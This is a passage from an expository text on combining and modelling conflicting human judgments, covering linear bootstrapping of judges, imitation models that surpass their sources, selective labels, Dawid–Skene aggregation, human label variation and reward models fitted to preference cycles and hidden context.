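Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five studies and nearly matched them on Goldberg's data. Equal weights beat them in all five. On the student data, equal weights even beat weights fitted to real outcomes, as the samples were small enough for chance to distort the fitted weights.

The sizes of the weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank cases in a similar order. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.8. It matters more to choose facts that bear on the outcome and to know whether each one raises or lowers it. Dawes thinks people are good at this and bad at combining the facts. In one study Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated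 the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the coded features did.

A model trained on an organization's records can beat its officials just by being consistent, while adding nothing to what a short list of relevant facts would provide. Beating them therefore doesn't show that the model has captured the organization's wisdom. The officials' knowledge still matters, since someone had to choose the facts and decide whether each counts for or against, and random weights with random signs would have failed. But a developer should compare any model trained on past decisions with an equal-weights formula before concluding that the decisions contributed more than those choices. The judges' weights clearly beat random ones only in the ellipse task, which was also the one where people learned the right answer after every trial. Officials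 who rarely find out how their decisions turned out have less opportunity to learn good weights.

Dawes knew of one published failure of bootstrapping. In that study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time on average, and the models of their judgments were right 72 percent of the time. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling the ratios, some of which had extreme values, and found that 72 percent of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80 percent right.

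### How large the gain is

Later reviews covered many more tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 task settings from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' answers correlated 0.55 on average with the correct ones, and the estimate for models of the judges, $G R_e$, averaged 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases can establish how accurate such a model is. Most of their settings were laboratory tasks.

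*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviews only tasks that resemble real decisions and leaves out studies in which judges received feedback. The models outperformed the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. On a subset of the studies, an estimate corrected for measurement error and similar problems was 0.23. But an organization has to work with the imperfect measurements in its files, so the uncorrected figure is probably closer to what it would see.

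The gain also varied a lot between tasks. Models of weather forecasters, who were already very accurate, did no better than the forecasters in four tasks predicting temperature and rainfall. In one study of estimating intelligence from inkblot tests, the models did worse than the judges by 0.14 to 0.19.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that modeling helps more when the researcher gives the judge a fixed list of facts than when the judge has to find or assess them. The average value of $C$ was 0.03 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, which suggests that judges in the second case were using information the researchers had not recorded. Most officials also have to find or assess facts themselves. The Harris County magistrates heard arguments about each defendant that never reached the data, so a formula fitted to the county's table could easily lose more from the missing information than it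 gains from consistency.

### Chess players rated 1000

A network that imitates many people can improve on them in a similar way, but the gain depends on how the developer uses its probabilities. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues prove that plain imitation, meaning sampling from the learned probabilities, cannot beat the best expert in the training data if each case went to an expert chosen at random. Because the model averages the experts' probabilities, its expected score is the average of their scores:

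$$\text{score of the model} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{score of expert } i \;\le\; \text{score of the best expert}$$

A developer can change this by lowering the model's temperature setting, which shifts probability toward the answers that are already likely. Close to zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues show that a model at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert exactly when always giving the most likely answer would.

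For example, three specialists might each face three equally common kinds of case, with four possible answers to each case. Each specialist always answers a different kind correctly and guesses at random on the other two, so each is right half the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4). For any case, a model trained on their pooled answers gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/6. The model is right half the time if it samples from these probabilities, like a single specialist, but every time if it always chooses the most likely answer.

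To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chess games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. They did not give the networks the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers measured each network's strength by having it play 300 games against a chess program set to three levels.

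At a temperature near zero, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, but the one capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. For the network capped at 1000, most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves but blunder in different ways, so the pooled model assigns little probability to their blunders.

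Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed because stronger players vary less in their moves. The moves in its training games were less diverse in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that this isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. An experiment with three networks can't exclude other explanations, such as a limit on how well a network of this size can learn chess from lists of moves. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results concern the removal of errors, and provide no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

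### Other ways to surpass the sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from, one of which is removing scattered errors. They trained language models on paragraphs written by simulated experts about an invented world, so they could control what each expert knew. To test error removal, they used experts who each knew as little as 20 percent of the facts and were wrong about the rest independently of one another. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers instead, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert.

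The second route, skill selection, works even if non-experts share the same misconceptions, provided that experts write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be their expected scores on a case, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ the shares of such cases in the data that each handled. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both by plain imitation only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

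A model that merely reproduces an office's probabilities can outperform its officials only if cases tend to go to the official who is better at them. Consider an office with two officials and two equally common kinds of claim. Each official is better at a different kind, and is right on 90 percent of those claims and 60 percent of the others, or 75 percent overall. If the office sends 80 percent of each kind to the official who is better at it, 84 percent of its decisions will be correct (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6), and a model that reproduces its probabilities will beat both officials. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that cases go to experts at random. An organization's system for assigning work can therefore contain useful knowledge, even if no one wrote it down.

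Skill generalization, in which the model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could, was much harder. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which facts often occur together. It answered more than 60 percent correctly when it could write out the intermediate step. In office records, the equivalent would be a claim that requires one department's knowledge of customs rules and another's knowledge of insurance.

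### When the most common answer is correct

Suppose every official in an office decides 70 percent of claims correctly. If their mistakes are random and independent, the correct decision is the most common one for every type of claim, and a model that always gives the most likely answer can approach 100 percent accuracy. If the officials all misread the same regulation and so get the same 30 percent of claim types wrong, the model will stay at 70 percent. Errors don't have to be perfectly independent for the model to outperform the officials, as long as the correct answer is still the most common one for each type of claim.

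Ana, Ben and Cal's office falls between these situations. If Ana's rule is correct, Ana is right about every claim and Ben and Cal are each right about half, so the office is right 67 percent of the time. The pooled model, giving its most likely answer, gets all the clear-cut claims right and, on average, half of the mixed ones, so it is right 75 percent of the time on average. It beats the office as a whole, but it can at best match Ana, and only if its answers on both types of mixed claim agree with hers by chance.

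All these comparisons also need a standard of success that doesn't come from the judges. Goldberg used diagnoses, and the chess networks won or lost games. If Ben's rule is the correct one, the same pooled model with the same files still scores 75 percent on average, but Ben is the official to match. The records don't show which official is correct, and for some preferences there is no correct answer.

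### Outcomes known only for approved cases

Even when a standard exists, an organization often sees the result of only one kind of decision. A lender finds out whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A developer can still train a model to imitate the decisions, since every file has one, but the missing outcomes make it hard to show that the model decides better than the officials. They can also skew a model trained on outcomes instead.

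For example, 100 people with weak credit files might apply to a bank whose loan officers meet each applicant. The officers approve the 20 who seem most reliable, and 18 of them repay. Of the 80 they refuse, 32 would have repaid, so the repayment rate for the whole group would have been 50 percent. A model trained only on the files and repayment records of the approved applicants would predict a rate of 90 percent for people with weak files. If the bank then uses the model to approve everyone with such a file, half of the loans will fail. Data from more loans approved by the officers would not correct the error, because the files don't record the impressions the officers used to select applicants.

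The same problem affects comparisons between people and models. In Dawes's study of graduate students, the equal-weights formula predicted later faculty ratings much better than the admissions committee had, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.19. But faculty could rate only students who had been admitted, and the committee's figure rests on 23 of them. The committee had already excluded the applicants it thought weakest, so its ratings of the rest had less room to vary and to correlate with the later faculty ratings. We can't tell from the data how either method would have ranked all the applicants. Dawes also notes that a good program helps the students it admits, which can make the committee's choices look wiser than they were.

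Inconsistent judges can make this problem easier to solve. Suppose the claims office audits every claim it pays and learns which were genuine. Ana and Ben both refuse undocumented claims that arrive late, so without Cal the office would never learn whether any of these were genuine. Cal pays half of them at random, which makes the paid ones a fair sample. If 40 percent of the paid ones are genuine, about 40 percent of the ones the three officials refused are probably genuine too. A more careful colleague who paid only the claims that sounded credible over the phone would make better decisions than Cal, but would leave the developer with a biased sample.

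## Modeling the judges separately

A pooled model merges Ana's rule and Ben's into a points system that neither of them uses. If the files show who made each decision, a developer can model the officials separately. Some methods use this information to work out a single correct decision for each case, and others preserve each official's answers.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for inferring correct decisions from conflicting ones. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method estimates the correct decisions and the judges' reliability together. Each judge gets a confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each correct answer, how often the judge gives each possible answer.

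Suppose three officials each decide the same 500 claims, half of which deserve approval. One official is strict and refuses 40 percent of deserving claims but never approves an undeserving one. The other two each get 80 percent of claims right. The algorithm receives only the votes. If the votes match these error rates exactly, it works as follows.

1. It takes the majority vote as a first guess at the correct decisions, which gives 218 approvals and 282 refusals.
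2. It compares each official's votes with that guess. The strict official approved 144 of the 218 and 6 of the 282, which gives the confusion matrix below. Each colleague approved 194 of the 218 and 56 of the 282.
3. It uses these matrices to recalculate the probability that each claim deserves approval.
4. It returns to step 2 with the new probabilities, counting a claim with a 31 percent probability as 0.31 of a deserving claim, and repeats until the numbers settle.

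| Current guess | Strict official approves | Strict official refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves approval | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Deserves refusal | 2.1% | 97.9% |

Consider a claim that only the strict official approved. The majority vote counts it as undeserving. In step 3, the algorithm multiplies the share of claims that deserve approval (218/500, or 0.436) by the probability of these three votes on a deserving claim. It does the same for undeserving claims and compares the results:

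$$\frac{0.436 \times 0.661 \times 0.110^2}{0.436 \times 0.661 \times 0.110^2 + 0.564 \times 0.0213 \times 0.801^2} \approx 0.31$$

The probability passes 50 percent in the fourth round and keeps rising toward 100 percent. One approval from an official who never approves undeserving claims eventually outweighs two refusals from less reliable colleagues.

The method assumes that every case has one correct answer and that, given this answer, the judges err independently. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) notes that the method treats disagreement as a nuisance. That is reasonable for the strict official and the two colleagues, but it fails in the claims office. If Ana, Ben and Cal each decided every claim, all eight combinations of their votes would be equally common. The algorithm doesn't look at the facts of a claim, so it could explain the votes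 equally well by assuming that Ana, Ben or even Cal is always right and the other two guess.

### Error or information

The objection to assuming one correct answer came mainly from people who study language. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) traces the debate. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that annotators often disagree because an item is ambiguous, not because somebody made a mistake. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so random error alone could not explain it. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) and called such variation an opportunity rather than a problem.

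*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that developers should preserve disagreement as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values. According to the paper, researchers first discarded disagreement as noise and later used it as a signal to improve models. The paper distinguishes disagreement from plain errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong box, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. Where an institution must reach one decision, the paper suggests following courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions.

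The argument for modeling judges separately is stronger for deciding whether a joke is offensive than for deciding whether to grant a refund. Two officials may have thoughtful reasons for reading a refund policy differently, but that doesn't justify giving two passengers with the same claim different answers. Their disagreement is still worth recording, since managers can use it to find where the policy is unclear.

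*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) describes a dataset built to separate error from variation. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of statements and explained each label. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them. A label was probably an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. If the annotator stood by it while others disagreed, it more likely reflects a real difference in interpretation.

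Chew and colleagues used these data to divide the variation into parts, much as a noise audit does. They modeled the chance that one annotator (the checker) accepts an answer written by another or by the same person (the author):

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + u_{\text{item}} + u_{\text{author}} + u_{\text{checker}} + u_{\text{author, checker}}$$

The last term captures pairs of people who accept each other's answers more or less often than their general habits would predict.

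| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who checked the answer | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The pairing of author and checker | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the answer | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people, and that this task is closer to having several legitimate readings than a single correct one. The figures only partly support this. The largest source of disagreement is that some checkers accepted more answers than others, which may reflect leniency rather than interpretation. The pairing term would be the clearest sign of shared readings, but it is much smaller than the item term. It also includes annotators checking their own answers, so it may partly measure how much people favor their own reasoning. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut. With only four annotators,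 any estimate of how much annotators vary is rough.

Their practical advice does not depend on this conclusion. If most disagreement comes from certain items, an organization should clarify those items and its instructions. If it comes from the people labeling them, a developer should keep each person's labels and model them separately.

### Soft labels

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the full distribution of votes. If two of three annotators call a comment offensive, a majority label sets the target probability of "offensive" at 1, while a soft label sets it at two-thirds. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority labels force models to express false confidence about ambiguous cases.

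*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets with two pretrained models. Two of the simplest methods, training on soft labels and entering each vote as a separate training example, did best in most cases. More elaborate methods, including several that trained directly on the measures used for scoring, did worse.

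The two winners are almost the same method. If three copies of a case carry the labels yes, yes and no, the average penalty is

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-p)$$

which is also the penalty for a soft label of two-thirds. The methods differ mainly in that separate examples give more weight to cases with more votes.

A developer with ordinary records can't make soft labels this way, because most cases have only one decision. Training on all the files already teaches a model the share of approvals among cases with the same facts, so soft labels would add nothing for the claims office. They help with unique cases, such as letters or photographs, where several people's opinions on one case provide information that the file lacks. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) shows how to build soft labels from only a few annotators by also asking how confident they are. An organization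 could do the same by having officials record their confidence with each decision.

### One output per judge

Soft labels record how much people disagreed but not who disagreed with whom. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) addresses this with a network that has one shared body and a separate output for each annotator. During training, each decision adjusts the shared body and the output for the person who made it. The shared body can therefore learn what the task requires from everyone's decisions, while each output learns how one person decides.

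This works even if each annotator labeled only some of the cases, just as each official usually decides only some of them. On seven subjective tasks, the method matched or outperformed the models it was compared with, and the spread among its outputs predicted human disagreement better than standard estimates of uncertainty. Davani and colleagues also point out that majority votes can give two similar sentences opposite labels because different people voted on them.

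A separate output for every official becomes impractical in an agency with thousands of officials, many of whom have decided few cases. One solution is an annotator embedding, a list of numbers that represents a person. The network takes this list and the case as input, and training adjusts the list along with the rest of the network, so people who decide alike can end up with similar numbers. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that Deng and colleagues improved performance on six of eight datasets with this approach. Another solution is to group annotators who tend to agree. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), models of such groups did better than both majority labels and a separate model for each annotator.

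Language models can also imitate a particular person from examples. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements competition, which 15 teams entered. The teams worked on four datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. In one task they predicted how the annotators' votes on each text would split, and in the other they predicted each annotator's answer.

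Two teams prompted a language model with an annotator's past answers, predicted that person's answer to a new text, and added up the predictions to estimate how the annotators would split. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this produced competitive results with ten examples per annotator. A third team added the annotators' age, gender and nationality. Nationality and ethnicity helped the most, but the team warned against relying on such information.

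Training on a person's history seems to work better than putting it in the prompt, at least for small models. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the four VariErr annotators, with three possible labels per item. A 4-billion-parameter model matched an annotator's label 47 percent of the time with no history, 54 percent with 50 examples in its prompt, and 64 percent after fine-tuning on that annotator's answers. Much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

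### How much the predictions improve

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels, soft labels and separate outputs on 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect had judged whether it was sexist. When the annotators judged 96 comments again in a later batch, they repeated their own answer in 93 percent of cases. Two different annotators agreed on only about 77 percent of comments, a figure calculated from the votes. Stable differences between people therefore seem to matter more here than changes in one person's answers, though some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers.

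Separate modeling still improved the predictions very little. Averaged over two networks and three dialects, all three methods predicted the majority label about equally well, scoring between 0.751 and 0.755 out of 1. The predicted share of "sexist" votes was off by 25 percentage points with majority labels, 24 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs. Soft labels generally brought predictions closer to the votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones, as would happen if the model simply became less certain about everything.

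None of the models could reliably identify which comments people would dispute. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, had similar difficulty with ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language, with correlations between predicted and actual disagreement of 0.29 to 0.45. Their models often underestimated disagreement on texts that divided people into opposing camps.

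This is discouraging for an organization that wants to send disputed cases to a senior official. Disputed cases are easier to find when the disagreement depends on recorded facts. In the claims office, anyone can find the disputed claims by looking for ones that are documented but late, or undocumented but on time.

A low overall error rate can also hide which cases a model gets wrong. Kang and Mussmann trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments, and it misclassified 5.3 percent of the comments. When they weighted each comment by how strongly the annotators agreed, the error rate fell to 1.8 percent, because most mistakes were on comments the annotators had disagreed about. Using the same weights in training did not consistently improve results.

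### Choosing whose judgments count

A developer who has modeled each judge still needs one decision per case. Taking a majority of the predicted answers lets whichever group supplied the most annotators decide. In Gordon and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022), the user explicitly chooses whose judgments count by specifying the makeup of a jury. For example, the user might reserve half the seats on a content moderation jury for people from the group a comment targets. The system then fills the seats with annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would judge the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of their averages.

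In the claims office, the composition of the jury determines the policy. If Ana has two seats and Ben has one, late claims with documentation get two votes out of three and on-time claims without it get one, so the jury follows Ana's rule on every claim. If the seats are reversed, it follows Ben's. If each has one seat, they tie on every mixed claim, and adding Cal doesn't break the tie because the best prediction for Cal is always 50 percent.

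With jury learning, someone has to choose the jury's composition and can then defend that choice, though the method doesn't determine which composition is fair. In a pooled model, each judge's influence depends on how many cases they were assigned, which may have nothing to do with whose judgment was best. If Ana had worked full time and Ben only on Fridays, a pooled model that gives its most likely answer would give Ana's answer where the two disagreed, because she decided more claims.

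### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how often any model can predict the next decision. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge gives answer $y$ in case $i$. The best strategy is to predict the most common answer, which gives an unavoidable error rate of

$$e_i = 1 - \max_y p_i(y)$$

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) averages this figure over all cases to find the ceiling on accuracy. In the claims office, the ceiling is 67 percent if the file doesn't name the official who will decide. If it does, a model can at best predict all of Ana's and Ben's decisions and half of Cal's, which raises the ceiling to 83 percent. The ceiling therefore depends on what the file contains as well as on how much the judges disagree.

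In real data, the ceiling is hard to estimate because most cases have few votes. If 80 percent of people would give one answer and 20 percent another, three annotators will be unanimous 52 percent of the time, which makes disagreement seem rarer than it is. Careless mistakes make it seem more common, because they look like real disagreement.

Inoshita estimated how much of a standard classifier's error was unavoidable because people disagreed about the labels. The data came from GoEmotions, a set of comments labeled for emotion by about three people each. The estimates ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method. A share above 100 percent is impossible, so the method that produced it must overestimate the disagreement. The only conclusion that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. A vendor who says a model has reached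 the limit set by human disagreement should therefore explain how they estimated that limit.

The ceiling limits how well a model can predict what a randomly chosen judge will say, not how good the model's decisions can be, so it doesn't conflict with Goldberg's finding that models can diagnose better than the clinicians they imitate.

### The claims office with names

Once each file names the official, a model of the claims office can recover Ana's and Ben's rules exactly. For Cal, it learns an approval rate near 50 percent for every type of claim. With 1,000 of Cal's files for each type, the observed rates will usually be within about 3 percentage points of 50. The developer can conclude that the recorded facts don't explain Cal's decisions, but not that Cal decides at random, because an official may have reasons that weren't recorded, as the Harris County bail cases showed.

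When a new claim arrives, the developer has to tell the model whose decision to predict. Asking for an average of the three brings back the pooled rule. Asking for Ana's decision gives a coherent rule, but nothing in the files shows that her rule is better than Ben's. To choose between them, the developer needs evidence other than the decisions, such as the office's written policy or an audit of which claims were genuine.

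Many developers will not have officials' names because of privacy rules like those for Spirit's data and French court rulings. A fixed code for each official is enough for separate modeling, but codes may not hide officials' identities if the files also contain their writing. When Chen and colleagues grouped 50 of an annotator's answers and explanations, a classifier correctly identified the annotator, out of four, 96 percent of the time.

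If the seller removes the codes too, the developer no longer knows which files belong together. Even with only four people to choose from, the classifier identified the right one from a single answer and explanation just 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

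## Learning one reward from judges who conflict

A reward model usually has no information about who made each comparison, so it has to fit everyone's choices with one set of scores. This can work even when the judges disagree. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal compared claims in pairs, choosing the one that deserved approval more. Ana and Ben tossed a coin whenever their rule rated two claims equally, and Cal always tossed a coin. The fitted scores would put documented, punctual claims at the top, claims with only one of those qualities level in the middle, and claims with neither at the bottom, which is the same as the pooled model's points system. But three judges who each rank consistently can produce majorities that no set of scores will match.

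### Score gaps cancel around a circle

In the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is $\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The penalty is cross-entropy again, so the best prediction for this pair is the share $p$ of raters who prefer $A$. The model predicts $p$ when the gap $r(A)-r(B)$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If two-thirds of raters prefer $A$, the best gap is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

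Now let three assessors rank three drafts.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | A | B | C |
| Assessor 2 | B | C | A |
| Assessor 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. This preference cycle is a relative of the court that found a contract and a breach but no liability, since every member is consistent and only the totals conflict. Each of the three votes calls for a score gap of $\ln 2$. But the gaps around a circle always cancel:

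$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0$$

To match the votes, this sum would have to be $3\ln 2$, about 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same sum to show that no scores can fit all three comparisons. More data or a larger network would not help.

If the developer collects all three pairs equally often, the model fits the data best by giving every option the same reward, so it predicts 50 percent for every comparison. Its average penalty is 0.693, while a model that knew the true shares would still average 0.637. A developer who watched only the penalty would probably not notice the problem.

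### The comparisons nobody made

The tie disappears when the sampling is uneven, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. If the developer collects only A–B and B–C comparisons, both reward gaps can be $\ln 2$, so A comes first and C last. The model then gives A an 80 percent chance of beating C, although two of the three assessors prefer C.

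| Pair left out | Fitted order | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| C–A | A, B, C | A |
| A–B | B, C, A | B |
| B–C | C, A, B | C |

The pair doesn't have to be missing altogether. If the developer collects C–A comparisons half as often as the others, A leads B by 0.17 points and B leads C by the same amount. That looks negligible, but the next stage of training magnifies it. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the original model:

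$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. A lead of 0.17 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 5 when $\tau = 0.1$ and by about 20 million when $\tau = 0.01$. Pásztor and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the smallest worked best.

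The choice of which items to compare therefore determines the result, even when nobody intends it to. In a company's archive, that choice depends on the workflow. A manager picks between the two drafts that arrived that morning, and nobody ever compares one department's drafts with another's.

### An average that overrules a majority

A reward model can also rank options against the majority's preference when there is no cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that influences a comparison but is not part of the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the date, or the instructions the rater received. They prove that a reward fitted across hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

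The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly, and scores free to take any value. The core of it is short. At the best fit, changing any one score slightly must leave the total penalty unchanged, which requires for every option $a$ that

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side is the option's predicted total of wins and the right side is its actual total. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must have a higher actual total too.

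*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can override a majority. Five raters rank three replies. From best to worst, three raters rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

| Reply | Share of raters who prefer it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 60% |
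| Y | 40% over X, 100% over Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% over X, 0% over Y | 20% |

Most raters rank reply X first, and it wins both of its pairings, but reply Y gets the highest score. The fitted model gives Y a 58 percent chance of beating X, although only 40 percent of raters prefer Y to X. Y scores highest because it always beats the third reply, Z, and without Z in the comparisons X would have scored highest.

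Choosing Y is defensible because no rater put it last, while two put X last. But a developer who fits a reward model adopts this voting rule, probably without having thought about voting rules.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 customers would get 1 point more value from other content and 20 would get 10 points more from the grant information. Customers would prefer the other content by 80 to 20, but the grant information would be worth 1.2 points more per customer on average. A model fitted by squared error to direct ratings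 of value would recover that average, though the company would then have to consider whether customers use the rating scale in the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested this on chatbot data from two groups of raters, one instructed to prefer helpful and honest answers and the other to prefer answers that did not go along with harmful requests. The method detected where the two sets of instructions conflicted. Penalizing outputs with a wide spread of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favor answers in which a user had tricked the chatbot into misbehaving. Developers can use a wide spread to spot a conflict, but they still have to decide whose preference should count.

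### How likely cycles are on paper

Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. They then calculate how likely a cycle is. If at least three labelers each rank $n$ responses, then

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which it is not. With three labelers ranking three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or 5.6 percent. Adding labelers raises that figure only to a little under 9 percent. Adding responses has a much larger effect, because every new triple is another chance for a cycle. Thirty responses contain ten separate triples, which already puts the probability of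 a cycle at 44 percent or more, and with 150 responses it is at least 94 percent.

The theorem depends on how the labelers form their rankings. In the simplest version, each labeler picks a ranking at random. In the more general version, every response has a weight, and a labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the others. The labelers have nothing in common except these weights. People who follow the same guidelines, or who all notice that one answer is false, will agree far more often than the theorem assumes.

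The theorem also counts any cycle, even one among responses that no one would choose. In another example by Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. No scores can match every majority, but a reward model would still rank the fourth response first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, labelers rank only a few responses and developers stop training before the model settles on a single answer.

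### Finer distinctions expose more conflict

Whether a reward model encounters a cycle depends on what it can tell apart. Such a model first converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that. Responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess penalty, the part above the unavoidable minimum, into two:

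$$\text{excess} = \underbrace{D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $p$ is the share of raters who prefer one response to another, $\tilde p$ is the average of that share over all pairs that look the same to the model, and $\Delta r$ is the score gap. The first part is information that the embedding throws away. The second is conflict that no single score can express.

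With the three assessors, a model that can't distinguish the drafts has an embedding loss of 0.057 and no agreement cost. A model that distinguishes all three drafts has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057. The better embedding moves the error from one term to the other without reducing it.

Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human comparisons of chatbot dialogues. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that more detailed embeddings can make a reward model worse.

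The mathematics doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If the richer embedding keeps everything in the coarser one, as their theory assumes, a score can always be computed without the extra detail, so the best possible fit can't get worse. Any rise in the total must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. A safer conclusion is that extra detail eventually stops helping, because the remaining error is disagreement between raters.

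### Alternatives to a single score

A developer can instead train a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model can represent a cycle exactly. The developer still needs a way to choose which response to give, and in a cycle every response loses to another. The proposed methods differ mainly in how they make that choice.

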